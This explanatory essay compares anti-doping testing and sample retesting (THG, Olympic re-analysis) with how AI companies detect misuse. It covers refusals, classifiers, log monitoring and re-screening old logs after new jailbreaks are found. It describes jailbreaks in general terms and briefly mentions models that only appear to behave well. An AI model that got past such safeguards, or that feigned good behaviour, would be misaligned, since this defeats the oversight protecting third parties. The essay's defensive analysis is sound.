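# Lessons from anti-doping enforcement for detecting misuse of AI models

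## How doping tests and AI misuse detection work

Anti-doping is the system of rules, tests and penalties that sports bodies use to try to stop athletes from using banned drugs and methods. AI misuse detection is a much newer practice in which companies that run AI models look for customers who use them to do harm, for instance to write malicious software, and block or ban the ones they find. In both fields, a test detects only what its designers know how to look for, so someone with a new drug, or a new way around a model's safeguards, may pass every existing check. A later test may catch them if someone has kept the evidence.

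Doping tests have lagged behind drug use for decades. Officials ran no tests for anabolic steroids at the 1972 Munich Olympics, although 68 percent of the track and field athletes there admitted in an anonymous survey that they had taken them before the Games. Steroid testing began four years later in Montreal. *Institutionelle Entwicklungslinien der Anti-Doping-Politik des Internationalen Olympischen Komitees* (Wassong, 2026) describes the same pattern for erythropoietin (EPO), a hormone that raises the number of red blood cells. EPO was the leading doping drug when French investigators raided the Festina cycling team at the 1998 Tour de France, but a valid test was not available until 2001. *Not So Fast…* (Strachan, 2022) reports that doping violations have affected 142 medal results at the Summer Olympics since 1968, and that 74 percent of those came to light retrospectively.

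The jailbreak is the AI counterpart of the undetectable drug. It is an input, or series of inputs, that gets an AI model to give help its safeguards should block. Jailbreaks also change over time, so *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) provides a benchmark for detectors that must keep up with them.

### A urine sample, from collection to appeal

The World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA), founded in 1999 after the Festina affair, writes the World Anti-Doping Code, accredits laboratories and checks that national agencies follow the rules. It also publishes the Prohibited List of substances and methods that athletes may not use. The International Testing Agency (ITA), founded in 2018, collects and stores samples for the Olympics and many sports federations. The Court of Arbitration for Sport (CAS) hears appeals.

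Suppose a doping control officer notifies a cyclist of a test after a race. Refusing the test is itself a rule violation and can bring a ban of up to four years (ITA, 2025). A member of the collection team, of the same sporting gender as the cyclist, watches the cyclist urinate so that nobody can swap the sample. At least 60 millilitres go into bottle A and 30 into bottle B. The cyclist seals both bottles, the officer checks the seals, and a form records any medicines taken in the past seven days. The bottles then travel to an accredited laboratory with a written record of who held them, when and where. The laboratory receives a code number but not the cyclist's name.

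Laboratory staff open bottle A first. *About Results Management*, a guide from SEARADO, a regional anti-doping body in Southeast Asia, lists three possible results. A negative result means they found nothing prohibited. An atypical finding may mean an abnormal level of something the body also makes itself. An adverse finding means they found a prohibited substance or its traces.

Even if a sample tests negative, the organisation that ordered the test or WADA may store it and analyse it again later. According to the ITA, samples can be stored for at most ten years, because the limitation period bars any prosecution after that. To protect the athlete, the new analysis can establish a violation only for substances and methods that were on the Prohibited List on the day the sample was collected.

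After an adverse finding, officials first check whether the cyclist has a medical exemption for the drug and whether everyone followed the procedure. If they find no exemption or procedural error, the cyclist receives written notice and, according to SEARADO's *Adverse Analytical Finding (AAF)*, has the right to have bottle B analysed and to attend the analysis or send a representative. For many substances, the cyclist is suspended from this point. The suspension ends if bottle B does not confirm the result from bottle A.

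If it does confirm the finding, the case is nearly made. Under WADA's *World Anti-Doping Code 2021* (2021), officials need not prove that the cyclist meant to dope, or even knew about the substance. Its presence is enough, which lawyers call strict liability, and fault affects only the punishment. The cyclist still has a right to a hearing before an independent panel, which must give reasons for its decision. An appeal can then go to CAS. Appeals can also work against athletes. In New Zealand, the Sport Integrity Commission's *Article 13* allows an appeal against a decision to drop an adverse finding.

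Anti-doping enforcement depends on athletes accepting the rules in advance, as a condition of taking part. The 2021 Code applies until its successor takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Sport Integrity Australia.

### A request to an AI model, from prompt to ban

Suppose a customer asks an AI model to write ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. The first obstacle is the model itself, which will normally refuse a plain request because its developers have fine-tuned it, or trained it further, on examples of how to answer irresponsible requests.

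The second obstacle is a real-time detector, usually a classifier, which is a separate AI system that reads the prompt, the answer or both and blocks what looks dangerous. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, described these detectors when it put Claude Fable 5 back into service in 2026. The company sorts cybersecurity requests into four categories, from prohibited to benign, and the middle two are hard to judge. A professional who tests a bank's defences and a criminal who attacks the bank may type the same words. According to Anthropic, the difference is who is doing the work and with what authorization, and neither is visible in the text. The company therefore sets a "safety margin", which means the detector deliberately blocks some harmless requests so that fewer harmful ones get through. It set a wider margin for Fable 5 than for earlier models.

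The third stage is offline monitoring, in which automated systems search the logs (stored prompts and answers, with their account and time) after the customer has received the reply. They can detect patterns that don't show in a single exchange, such as an account whose requests the filters keep blocking. Human reviewers may then judge whether the flagged material is misuse, a novelist's research or a detector's mistake. According to Clifford's *Preventing AI Misuse*, an overview from the GPT-4 period for the research organisation GovAI, the company can then warn the customer, reduce their access for a time or ban them. Some companies could also check customers' identities at the start; a reader's comment on *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AIs* lists such checks among several layered defences.

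A successful jailbreak defeats the first two layers together, so the model helps the user and the detector doesn't flag the conversation. The unflagged log is the closest AI equivalent to a frozen doping sample that tested negative.

When a company learns of a jailbreak months after it was used, the usual remedy protects only future conversations. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025), for instance, describes a hypothetical developer that pays for reports of jailbreaks and adds each new one to the training data of both the model and its classifiers, but this leaves old conversations unexamined. The guidance in *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) calls on organisations to record which detector version screened which data, so that they can scan the data again once detection improves significantly. Keeping these records is a modest step, but without them a company would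 not know which of its logs the old detector had cleared.

Re-screening would also require a rule about which date's standards apply. In sport, a retest uses the prohibited list in force on the day the sample was collected. Anthropic's draft 0-to-4 scale for grading jailbreaks instead compares each one with the tools available at the time of assessment. A jailbreak that led a model to find the Log4Shell software flaw in December 2021, before anyone else could find it, would rank as serious, but the same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner now detects the flaw. Using the assessment date makes sense for deciding what to repair first, but it would be the wrong date for judging what a customer did in 2021.

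The two procedures differ most in who carries them out. In sport, one body collects the sample, a laboratory analyses it without knowing the athlete's name, and a separate panel decides the case. An AI company can write and store the log, run the detector and close the account itself. But its record is far fuller. Testers see a cyclist on a few days a year and look for chemical traces of earlier doping, whereas a complete log contains the act itself, word for word.

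These methods don't cover models that people download and run on their own machines, where the company has no logs to search. Clifford points out that users can switch off these models' filters by changing a few lines of code, and that nobody can reliably oversee what they do afterwards.

### Why a good detector can be wrong most of the time

If a doping or AI misuse test screens 1,000 people and 20 of them have broken the rules, the base rate, or share of real violations among everyone tested, is 2 percent. A sensitivity of 90 percent means that the test catches 18 of those 20, and a specificity of 95 percent means that it correctly clears 931 of the 980 innocent people.

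| | Flagged | Cleared | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broke the rules | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Did not | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 67 | 933 | 1,000 |

Precision is the share of flagged people who really broke the rules: 18 out of 67, or 27 percent. Nearly three flags in four point at someone innocent, although the test sounds accurate. The general formula is:

precision = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ [(sensitivity × base rate) + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)]

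Since violations are usually rare, precision tends to depend mostly on the second term in the denominator, the false positives. Raising specificity in the example to 99.9 percent reduces the number of innocent people flagged from 49 to about one, which lifts precision to about 95 percent.

This matters when reading published scores for AI detectors. *Recursive language models for jailbreak detection* (2026) reports sensitivity (also called recall), precision and the false positive rate, which is one minus specificity. It tests each version of the system on 400 adversarial cases and 200 benign prompts, so two thirds of the inputs are adversarial. On that mix, the hypothetical test above would have a precision of 97 percent. Among ordinary customers, where perhaps one in a thousand is attempting misuse, its precision would be less than 2 percent.

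Nobody knows the true rate of doping or AI misuse, because people who escape detection count as clean. According to Wassong, the International Testing Agency's programme at the 2024 Paris Olympics produced 5 positive tests from 6,130 samples. That detection rate, less than one in a thousand, may be lower than the true rate of doping, and the samples can be retested until 2034.

Re-screening people whom an earlier test cleared lowers precision, because that test has already removed most of the guilty from the pool. Suppose next year's detector catches every violator, still clears 95 percent of the innocent, and is run on the 933 people whom the first test cleared. It finds the 2 violators the first test missed and, if the two tests' mistakes are unrelated, also flags about 47 innocent people. Precision falls to 4 percent. A company that wants to re-screen old logs therefore needs either a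 detector with very few false alarms or a reliable way to confirm each flag before acting on it. Sport can confirm a positive result by testing the second bottle of the athlete's sample. More false alarms are acceptable in real-time detection, because wrongly blocking a prompt annoys a customer, while wrongly closing an account may leave a business without its tools.

### What sport might lend

No published work seems to apply anti-doping methods to people who misuse AI models, though several come close. Wendy Grossman, in netwars' *Delve*, compares the contest over spotting AI-written prose to the arms race in doping, but her subject is authorship. Her column netwars' *Dethroned*, which draws on a paper with Jon Crowcroft, calls anti-doping "essentially a security system" but does not apply the idea to AI. *AI-based approach for improving the detection of blood doping in sports* (2022) uses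 AI to detect doping. Writers on AI safety have also compared models that only appear to behave well to the cyclist Lance Armstrong, who doped for years without getting caught, but their concern is misconduct by the model, not its user. Scholars of AI governance tend to look for precedents outside sport. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews proposals that borrow from the International Atomic Energy Agency, the climate panel IPCC, the physics laboratory CERN and the aviation body ICAO.

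Anti-doping authorities use three methods against drugs they cannot yet detect. They retest old samples with new analyses. They also profile athletes, as in the Athlete Biological Passport, comparing each athlete's measurements over months or years to look for effects of doping that remain after the drug has gone. Finally, they impose sanctions, mainly bans and the loss of results, which are meant to deter athletes from doping today even if they would only be caught later.

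Any of these would work on AI conversations only if the evidence still exists. Sport may keep a sample for ten years, but an AI company may delete a log much sooner or, under an agreement called zero data retention, never store it. People must also be able to trust the evidence. Grossman recalls the security writer Bruce Schneier's 2006 objection that an athlete accused years later has less chance to contest the finding, because nobody can repeat the original test. She replies that the B sample partly answers this objection. A log has no equivalent unless someone creates one, for example by having another party hold a sealed copy.

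The evidence must also identify a person. A witness watches the cyclist produce the urine sample, but a log identifies only an account, which several people may share or a thief may have taken over. The penalty must also be hard to avoid. A doping ban under WADA's Code has automatic effect "in every sport in every country", so a banned cyclist has nowhere else to race, but a customer banned by one AI company can try another. Even in sport, a late penalty cannot undo all the harm. Grossman and Crowcroft argue that retrospective testing cannot bring fairness, because the cheats have already had the ceremony and years of rewards. AI misuse may harm third parties, such as a hospital locked out of its files for a week, and a later penalty cannot undo that disruption.

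## The steroid THG: testing stored samples for a newly discovered drug

In the summer of 2003, American anti-doping officials learned of tetrahydrogestrinone (THG), a steroid that no laboratory could detect. Patrick Arnold, a chemist, had created the drug, which its users called "the Clear". Athletes got it from the Bay Area Laboratory Co-Operative (BALCO), a supplements company near San Francisco run by Victor Conte. By January 2004, sports bodies had tested about 3,000 stored urine samples for it.

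### From a used syringe to a test

According to a chronology from the US Anti-Doping Agency (USADA), an anonymous caller reported on 5 June 2003 that Conte was distributing an undetectable steroid. A syringe with some liquid left in it arrived the next day. USADA sent part of the liquid to Don Catlin's accredited laboratory at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA). Within two weeks the staff had found an unknown steroid in the liquid, and by mid-July they had worked out the steroid's structure and named it.

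Earlier tests had missed THG for two reasons. Laboratories usually tested for steroids with a gas chromatograph, which vaporises a sample and separates its components, and a mass spectrometer, which breaks each component into charged fragments and measures their masses. They set these instruments to detect the fragments of steroids they already knew, which did not include THG. A wider search might also have missed THG, because the drug broke down when technicians attached chemical groups to the steroids to help them vaporise.

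Catlin's group described the discovery, synthesis and detection of THG in a 2004 paper. They made the steroid by adding hydrogen to gestrinone, a known drug, which gave them a pure sample to compare with athletes' urine. They tested for it with liquid chromatography, which separates the components without vaporising them first, so they could skip the step that destroyed THG.

USADA also asked an Australian laboratory to synthesise THG, a chemist in Minnesota to check the structure and a primate centre in Texas to study the drug in animals. By late October every accredited laboratory had the detection method and a reference sample. USADA's *2003 Annual Report* (2003) calls this one of the fastest moves ever from a tip to a worldwide test.

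The informant, sprint coach Trevor Graham, made this speed possible by supplying the drug itself. With only a list of names, USADA would have known whom to suspect but not what to look for in their urine. Graham's athletes competed against other BALCO customers, and Conte complained of "jealous competitive coaches", but the laboratory didn't have to trust Graham's motives because it could analyse the liquid. Someone who reports a new jailbreak to an AI company can likewise supply the working prompt.

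### What the stored samples contained

The Taipei Times (2003) reported that USADA retested 350 samples from the US track and field championships in June and another 100 from random tests outside competition. On 23 September Catlin's laboratory reported THG in the urine of four American athletes and Dwain Chambers, the British sprinter and European 100 metres champion. Chambers had given his sample in Germany on 1 August. The laboratory knew the structure of THG by then, but USADA did not announce the discovery until October, so users had no warning. The retests also uncovered several cases of modafinil, a stimulant used to treat narcolepsy.

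The international athletics federation, the IAAF, then retested 402 samples from the August world championships in Paris. *Two positive THG tests from Paris* (Vignal, 2003) reported that two were positive. Eurosport's *Positive A sample* (2003), citing the French newspaper L'Équipe, identified the athletes as Chambers and the American shot-putter Kevin Toth. Other samples had already exposed both men, so the Paris retests seem to have caught nobody new.

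The National Football League (NFL) retested 1,700 stored samples for THG and found four positives, all from players who were with the Oakland Raiders at the time, according to the Sun Journal (2004). The league began looking for THG in its regular tests on 6 October 2003, and more than 4,000 tests after that date found none. At the earlier rate, there would have been about nine positives. The comparison is rough because all four positives came from one team, but it suggests that users stopped once they knew a test existed. If so, the league could have caught them only by retesting old samples.

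Other sports found no THG. World Rowing's *A clean start to 2004* (2011) reports that every sample from the 2003 world rowing championships tested negative. The swimming federation decided to retest all 312 samples from its Barcelona championships, according to Swimming World's *FINA To Test for Designer Steroid THG*. In January 2004 the International Olympic Committee announced that samples from the 2002 Salt Lake City Winter Games contained no THG. The committee's president, Jacques Rogge, said this confirmed a "gut feeling" that few athletes had used it, according to FasterSkier's *SLC Samples Clean of THG* (2004).

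That conclusion may be too generous. Athletes take steroids mainly to build strength in training, and the French doping specialist Gérard Dine told L'Équipe that THG would do no good during a competition. Even a better test of samples from a championship could therefore miss athletes who had stopped taking the drug early enough for it to clear their urine.

The American, Paris and NFL retests together covered about 2,550 samples and produced about ten positives, or 0.4 percent. A test with 95 percent specificity would also have flagged about 127 samples that contained no THG. The THG test could be far more specific because the laboratory compared each suspect sample with the pure drug, and few other substances would match it in both instruments.

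### A banned drug that was not on the list

A retest uses the prohibited list that was in force on the day the sample was collected. In August 2003 the athletics list did not name THG, but the rules also prohibited substances chemically or pharmacologically related to a listed one. Chambers was the first athlete to contest a THG case under that clause.

Chambers's lawyers accepted that THG resembled banned steroids but argued that resemblance alone could not make it a doping offence. Nobody had shown that it improved human performance. In February 2004 a UK Athletics panel rejected the argument and banned Chambers for two years. According to Rowbottom (2004), in *Athletics*, the panel ruled that THG was chemically and pharmacologically related to gestrinone and "directly derived" from it. Chambers's solicitor described the ruling more narrowly in a statement in The Independent's *Athletics*,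 saying that the panel had treated the chemical relationship as sufficient while noting that there was no clinical evidence of an effect in humans.

The objection has some merit, because a small change to a molecule can weaken or remove its effect. But a rule requiring clinical evidence would have protected drugs whose makers never ran trials. Laboratory evidence also supported the panel. According to *In Vitro Androgen Bioassays as a Detection Method for Designer Androgens*, a test in yeast cells confirmed that THG strongly activates the androgen receptor, the protein through which anabolic steroids act.

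UK Athletics spent nearly all of its £300,000 annual budget for such disputes defending the rule, and called Catlin and a senior USADA scientist as witnesses. UK Anti-Doping still relied on the principle in *UKAD vs Gareth Warburton* (2015), where it treated another unlisted designer steroid as prohibited because the World Anti-Doping Code covered substances with "a similar chemical structure or similar biological effect(s)".

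An AI company can get the same protection if its terms prohibit the harmful use itself, such as writing ransomware for an attack, and not just particular jailbreaks. Someone who uses a new jailbreak for that purpose then breaks an existing rule.

### Urine cases and testimony cases

A positive urine test for THG was enough to ban five athletes. Chambers's solicitor said UK Athletics never suggested that he had taken the drug knowingly, but under strict liability this made no difference. USADA also pursued other BALCO customers who had not tested positive for THG. The table shows the bans in both groups.

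| Athlete | Main basis of the case | Ban |
|---|---|---|
| Dwain Chambers | THG in urine | 2 years |
| John McEwen | THG and modafinil in urine | 2 years |
| Melissa Price | THG in urine | 2 years |
| Kevin Toth | THG and modafinil in urine | 2 years |
| Regina Jacobs | THG in urine | 4 years |
| Kelli White | Other evidence, including an admission | 2 years |
| Alvin Harrison | Other evidence | 4 years |
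| Michelle Collins | Other evidence | 8 years, later 4 |
| Tim Montgomery | Other evidence, mainly White's testimony | 2 years |
| Chryste Gaines | Other evidence, including White's testimony | 2 years |

Tim Montgomery's case shows how much harder the second route was. Montgomery held the 100 metres world record and had never failed a drug test. In the Court of Arbitration for Sport's *USADA v. M. & IAAF* (2005), which refers to athletes by initials, USADA presented seven types of evidence, including BALCO files, statements by Conte and results from 56 urine tests over five years. USADA argued that the urine results showed his natural steroid levels falling and then recovering, an early use of the reasoning behind longitudinal profiles.

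The panel decided the case on testimony about one conversation. Kelli White, a fellow sprinter who had admitted doping, said that Montgomery had asked her in Portugal in March 2001 whether the Clear made her calves tight. She told him it did, and he then telephoned someone and passed on her answer. Montgomery chose not to testify, and nobody contradicted White's account. The arbitrators found her wholly credible and did not analyse the rest of the evidence.

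Montgomery's ban came almost 18 months after the formal charge, whereas UK Athletics banned Chambers about four months after he learned of his positive test. USADA also depended on the government for its documents, because a sports body has no power to search a company's offices. Federal agents had seized the files in a search of BALCO, and the US Senate later passed them to USADA.

Other evidence can, however, prove earlier doping than a urine sample can. The arbitrators cancelled Montgomery's results from the date of the conversation in 2001, more than two years before anyone had a test for THG. The IAAF later annulled Chambers's results from January 2002 to August 2003 as well, including team results, so his teammates lost those results too.

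### Who may retest a sample

The NFL had stored samples and a test for THG, but its players' union disputed its right to retest the samples. The league argued that it could test any sample, old or new. The union replied that nothing in the drug policy permitted retesting, as the Los Angeles Times' *NFL Delays Penalties for Early THG Users* reported.

The two sides settled in July 2004. Three of the Raiders paid fines equal to three games' pay instead of serving the usual four-game suspension, and agreed to stricter testing for the rest of their careers. The fourth, Bill Romanowski, had announced his retirement, and his case was still pending. The league said that from then on it would treat newly discovered steroids like known ones. The dispute arose because the league had no clear rule before it reopened the samples.

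Major League Baseball did not retest any samples, because its agreement with the players' union did not allow it. In 2003 it had taken two urine samples from each of more than 1,400 players for an anonymous survey of how common steroid use was. Most of the samples were gone by April 2004, according to Gloster (2004). About 500 survived only because a grand jury investigating BALCO had subpoenaed baseball's drug tests.

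One of the surviving samples came from Barry Bonds, the San Francisco Giants hitter. It tested negative in 2003, but the government later found THG in it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Judge releases court papers in case against Barry Bonds*. Federal investigators seized the sample in 2004 and had the UCLA laboratory test it in 2006, The Washington Times (2011) reported during Bonds's trial on charges of lying to the grand jury. The jury convicted him only of obstruction of justice, and an appeals court overturned that conviction in 2015.

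Baseball had promised the players anonymity and no penalties, but that promise could not bind prosecutors, who wanted the samples for a different purpose. The same risk applies to any organisation that keeps evidence for later testing, including an AI company that stores its customers' conversations.

### Searching for drugs nobody has reported

Laboratories can sometimes find a designer steroid without an informant. In 2002 Catlin's group identified norbolethone, a steroid that no company had marketed, in an athlete's urine. The group recognised it from measurements made during clinical trials in the 1960s. No such measurements existed for THG, and chemists could keep altering steroids almost without limit, so laboratories needed methods that did not depend on knowing each molecule in advance.

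One approach is to look for features that many steroids share. *Screening for unknown synthetic steroids in human urine* describes how to do this with a mass spectrometer that has three stages. The first selects molecules by mass, the second breaks them apart and the third measures the fragments. In a targeted test, the laboratory sets the first stage to the mass of a known drug. In an untargeted search, called a precursor ion scan, it sets the third stage to a fragment that related steroids have in common and sweeps the first stage across many masses. Any molecule that produces the fragment shows up, even if nobody has described it before. Laboratories still needed such methods after THG. *Screening for Synthetic Steroids in Human Urine by LC-ESI-MS/MS*, from the anti-doping laboratory in Cologne, reports that another designer steroid, madol, became known in February 2005.

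A second approach, the bioassay, detects drugs by their effects. Scientists expose cells containing the androgen receptor to a sample and test whether anything in it activates the receptor. This can reveal drugs that share no structure with steroids, including a newer class called SARMs, which a search for steroid fragments could miss. But the body's own testosterone also activates the receptor, and the test does not identify which substance caused the reaction. Researchers who used a bioassay to detect THG in urine combined it with mass spectrometry.

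An AI detector trained on known jailbreak prompts resembles the targeted test, while one that judges whether the model's answer gives dangerous help is closer to the bioassay. The second detector may catch a jailbreak that nobody has reported, but it may also flag legitimate work.

Even drugs that chemists have known for decades can escape detection. Trestolone dates from the 1960s and is about ten times as potent as testosterone at building muscle. Online sellers offer it openly, yet no anti-doping laboratory had reported it in a sample for two decades, according to *Investigations Into the Human Metabolism of Trestolone (7α‐Methyl‐19‐Nortestosterone)* (Piper, Fusshöller and Thevis, 2025). Perhaps few athletes use it, but Piper and colleagues suspect that the drug and its breakdown products are hard to detect with the usual chromatography, and they have re-examined how the human body breaks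 it down.

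## Retesting Olympic samples from Beijing 2008 to Rio 2016

Sports bodies retested their stored samples for THG within months of the competitions, but the International Olympic Committee (IOC) is prepared to wait much longer. The IOC has stored samples from every Games since Athens in 2004, according to its *Olympic Games Re-Analysis Programme*. During the 2008 Beijing and 2012 London Games, laboratories found 13 positives in about 9,800 samples, by Wassong's figures. Retests of some of those samples later revealed another 138 rule violations.

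### How long-term metabolites exposed old steroids

Most of the athletes caught by these retests had used anabolic steroids that had been on the market for decades, above all stanozolol and dehydrochloromethyltestosterone (DHCMT, also known as oral turinabol). AP's *Medalist among 7 athletes caught doping in fresh tests* (2026) notes that East Germany's state doping programme made DHCMT famous. Laboratories could already detect both drugs, but only for a limited time after the last dose, so an athlete could train on them, stop early enough and pass the test at the Games.

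The body breaks a steroid down into several products, called metabolites, and clears them at different speeds. A long-term metabolite stays detectable in urine much longer than those the laboratories tested for earlier. It may be present only in tiny amounts, so chemists have to discover it before they can set their instruments to detect it.

In a simple model, the amount of a metabolite in urine halves over a fixed period, its half-life. The length of time for which a test can detect it is then:

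detection window = half-life × log₂(starting amount ÷ smallest detectable amount)

Suppose a steroid's main metabolite starts at 64 times the smallest detectable amount and halves every day. It becomes undetectable after 6 days. A minor metabolite starts at only 8 times the detectable amount but halves every 10 days, so it remains detectable for 30 days. An athlete who stops two weeks before the Games would pass a test for the main metabolite but fail one for the minor metabolite. Better instruments also extend the detection period, especially for metabolites that clear slowly. If a laboratory can detect a tenth of the previous amount, the period grows by about 3 days for the main metabolite and 33 days for the minor one.

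These numbers are invented. Real clearance varies with the dose and the athlete, so testers can't tell from a long-term metabolite exactly when someone took the drug, though this matters little under strict liability.

Weightlifting shows how much the longer window mattered. In *Doping practices in international weightlifting*, Kolliari-Turner, Oliver and colleagues (2021) counted 61 lifters with violations from retests of the Beijing and London samples, about 12 percent of the 515 who competed. Stanozolol or DHCMT caused 58 of the cases. Thirty-four of the lifters were medallists, more than in any other sport.

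### Beijing and London

The IOC reopened the Beijing samples twice. In 2009 laboratories looked for CERA, a long-acting form of EPO, and five athletes failed, including Rashid Ramzi, who had won gold in athletics for Bahrain. The IOC ran the second round before the 2016 Rio Games to keep dopers from competing again. From August 2015 it gathered intelligence with WADA and the sports federations to decide which samples to reopen. The IOC (2017) reports that it selected 1,053 Beijing samples and that the second round produced 60 more violations.

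That makes 65 athletes in all. Wassong gives 54 without explanation, but 65 is the better figure because the IOC names all 65 athletes, and German Sport University Cologne's web page about the retests, *IOC*, has the same total.

The IOC gives no total for withdrawn medals, but its list marks 43 of the 65 athletes as medallists. The count of 43 may be one too high, because the list includes 17 weightlifters with medals, while Kolliari-Turner and colleagues count 16.

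London 2012 had the largest retesting programme of any Games, which the IOC began and the ITA finished. According to the ITA's *Re-analysis Program Olympic Games London 2012*, the two bodies retested 2,727 samples, more than half of those collected, and found 73 violations. The IOC withdrew 31 medals. Most of the cases came from the long-term metabolite test, which did not exist when laboratories first analysed the samples in 2012.

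When choosing which London samples to retest, the two organisations considered the risk of doping in each sport and country, information from investigations, and whether the urine was still in good condition. Weightlifters committed 36 of the violations, track and field athletes 28, and athletes in all other sports nine.

### Why Rio produced fewer cases

For the Rio samples, the ITA asked a group of experts to compare the analyses available in 2016 with current ones, so that it could choose methods that might find something new. The ITA (2023) then planned the retests in two phases, starting with athletes who were still competing, so that it could finish their samples before the 2024 Paris Games, and leaving the rest for 2025.

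In March 2024 the ITA (2024) reported the first finding, that the track cyclist Christos Volikakis had tested positive for a SARM, one of the newer drugs that act like steroids. Two weightlifters followed in July, according to AP: Mohamed Mahmoud of Egypt, who had won bronze, and Alexandr Spac of Moldova. Seven more athletes in January 2026 brought the total to ten. In March the ITA (2026) announced an eleventh, an Egyptian weightlifter who had placed fifth.

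The limitation period for the Rio samples expired in the summer of 2026, but cases opened before then can continue. On 18 September the Court of Arbitration for Sport ruled against Soslan Daurov, a Belarusian wrestler who had finished fifteenth. The ITA announced the ruling in October but did not give a final total for the programme. The best available count is therefore 11 adverse findings, some of which may not yet be established violations. Two of the 11 athletes had won medals, both bronze in weightlifting.

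The number is probably lower mainly because the Rio laboratory already had the long-term metabolite test in 2016. Retesting a sample with the same method should find little new. According to the ITA (2026), the January cases came mostly from metabolites discovered since 2016 and from more sensitive instruments. Four of the seven athletes tested positive for methandienone, another old steroid, and two for DHCMT, which the 2016 test could still miss even though dozens of athletes had already been caught using it.

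But the earlier use of the metabolite test cannot be the whole explanation. If testing during the Rio Games had caught the same kind of athlete that retesting of the London samples caught, the Rio laboratory should have reported dozens of positives. It reported six, according to Wassong. Some athletes may have learned about the new test and stopped earlier or changed drugs, and others were absent. Russia, which had the most violations in both earlier programmes, sent no weightlifters to Rio and only one track and field athlete because of bans.

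Testing for Rio was also patchy. Bouchez and Guillou (2016), in *Aux Jeux de Rio, la grande passoire des contrôles antidopage*, summarised a critical report by independent observers. A few days before the opening ceremony, 4,125 of the athletes entered had not been tested that year, and 1,913 of them competed in the ten sports with the highest risk of doping. Officials did not test 71 percent of the athletes during the Games. Laboratories can retest only the samples that were collected, so the small number of findings is weak evidence that the Rio Games were cleaner.

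### Comparing the yields

The yield of a retesting programme is the share of retested samples that lead to a violation.

| Games | Positives during the Games | Samples retested | Violations from retests | Yield | Medals affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing 2008 | 6 | 1,053 | 65 | About 6% | 43 medallists on the IOC's list |
| London 2012 | 7 | 2,727 | 73 | 2.7% | 31 medals withdrawn |
| Rio 2016 | 6 | No final figure | At least 11 adverse findings | Unknown | 2 medallists among the findings |

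It is unclear whether the 1,053 Beijing samples include those retested in 2009, but the yield is about 6 percent either way.

When officials choose the most suspicious samples first, the yield falls as they work through the rest, so Beijing's higher yield does not mean that more athletes doped there. London's yield fell in this way. By November 2017 the IOC had selected 584 London samples for its main programme, and these had led to 44 cases, a yield of 7.5 percent, which was higher than Beijing's. The other 2,143 or so samples in the final total produced at most 29 more cases, or 1.4 percent.

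The retesting yields therefore give only a minimum for how common doping was. The 73 London violations equal about 1.5 percent of the roughly 5,000 samples collected there, ten times the share that tested positive during the Games. That figure would not include athletes who stopped doping before even the longer detection window opened, or who used methods that still have no test.

Choosing samples carefully doesn't guarantee that retesting will find doping. In 2019 police in Austria and Germany exposed a blood-doping ring run by the German doctor Mark Schmidt. Cycling's anti-doping foundation then assessed riders and samples from 2013 to 2019 and chose more than 800 samples to retest. L'Équipe's *Aucun positif dans les réanalyses de l'UCI* (2020) reported that all were negative. Schmidt admitted doping athletes since 2012 but named nobody. The police gave the foundation a reason to retest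 but apparently no new way to detect blood doping. A transfusion of an athlete's own blood contains no foreign drug for a laboratory to find. In the THG case, by contrast, the informant had supplied the drug itself.

Retesting has nevertheless changed more Olympic medal results than testing at the Games has. A second study by Kolliari-Turner's group covers the 134 doping violations that affected medals at the Summer Games from 1968 to 2012. *The impact of sample retention and further analysis on doping behavior*, a simulation study, cites its finding that stored samples exposed 57 percent of them. The changes often came late. The IOC's list dates 60 of the 65 Beijing decisions to 2016 and 2017, about eight years after the Games.

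### When to open the bottle

Part of that delay is deliberate. Each analysis uses up some of the urine, so a laboratory can test a sample only a few times. The IOC therefore preferred to wait for a new test before retesting a sample, unless it had intelligence about a particular group of athletes. In 2017 it was holding back some London samples in the hope of better tests for blood transfusions, growth hormone and drugs like EPO. An AI company doesn't face this trade-off, because it can run new detectors over the same log as often as it likes.

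Retesting samples later can detect more drugs, but a doper can keep competing in the meantime. The Kazakh weightlifter Ilya Ilin won gold in Beijing and again in London, and the IOC announced its decisions on both results on the same day in November 2016. The ITA reduced this problem for Rio by retesting active athletes' samples first. Retired athletes can no longer take anyone's place, so leaving their samples until the last year does less harm.

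The limitation period, which sets the final date for retesting, was eight years for the Beijing and London samples and ten for any sample collected from 2015 onwards. Rio was the first Summer Games with the longer limit. The two extra years seem to have been valuable, since eight of the 11 Rio findings came in 2026, after the old limit would have expired. With a 2024 deadline, the ITA would have worked faster and might have found some of them anyway, but only with the methods available then.

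A longer limit can't help if the drug has left the body by the time of the Games, so it may be more useful to store samples from the months of training beforehand. Before the Tokyo Games, the IOC approved up to 5 million US dollars to store such samples, collected by federations and national agencies, for up to ten years. Kolliari-Turner and colleagues recommend also storing samples from weightlifting's world and continental championships.

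Storing samples after the Games is now routine. The ITA (2026) is keeping all 3,053 samples from the 2026 Winter Games for up to ten years, although it had reported no violations from them by April.

### Protecting an athlete accused years later

Officials judge an old sample by the rules in force when it was collected, so the London retests used the 2012 Prohibited List and the Rio retests used the 2016 one. WADA banned meldonium, a heart drug, from January 2016, so an athlete whose London sample contains it has not broken any rule. This is fair because athletes in 2012 could know which drugs were forbidden, even if they could also guess which ones the laboratories would miss.

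The athlete can still ask for an analysis of bottle B. If the athlete doesn't, the ITA treats the finding as a confirmed violation. The second bottle guards against contamination or a mix-up when the laboratory opened the first. It protects less against a flaw in the new method, because the laboratory would use the same method on both bottles. It also fails if someone has swapped the urine in both, as happened at the 2014 Sochi Winter Games.

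Samples also deteriorate, even in a freezer. Decay can destroy traces of a synthetic steroid, but it is very unlikely to create them in the urine of someone who never took the drug. Deterioration therefore reduces a test's sensitivity more than its specificity, which mainly benefits athletes who doped. The risk of a false positive is greater for tests that measure the body's own hormones, because bacteria can change their levels.

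The selection of samples for retesting also needs safeguards. Until 2019 the IOC chose the samples, although it also organised the Games and had an interest in their reputation. It then handed selection and case management to the ITA. The selection criteria are public, but the exact choice of samples remains secret so that athletes cannot predict it.

### What a reallocated medal restores

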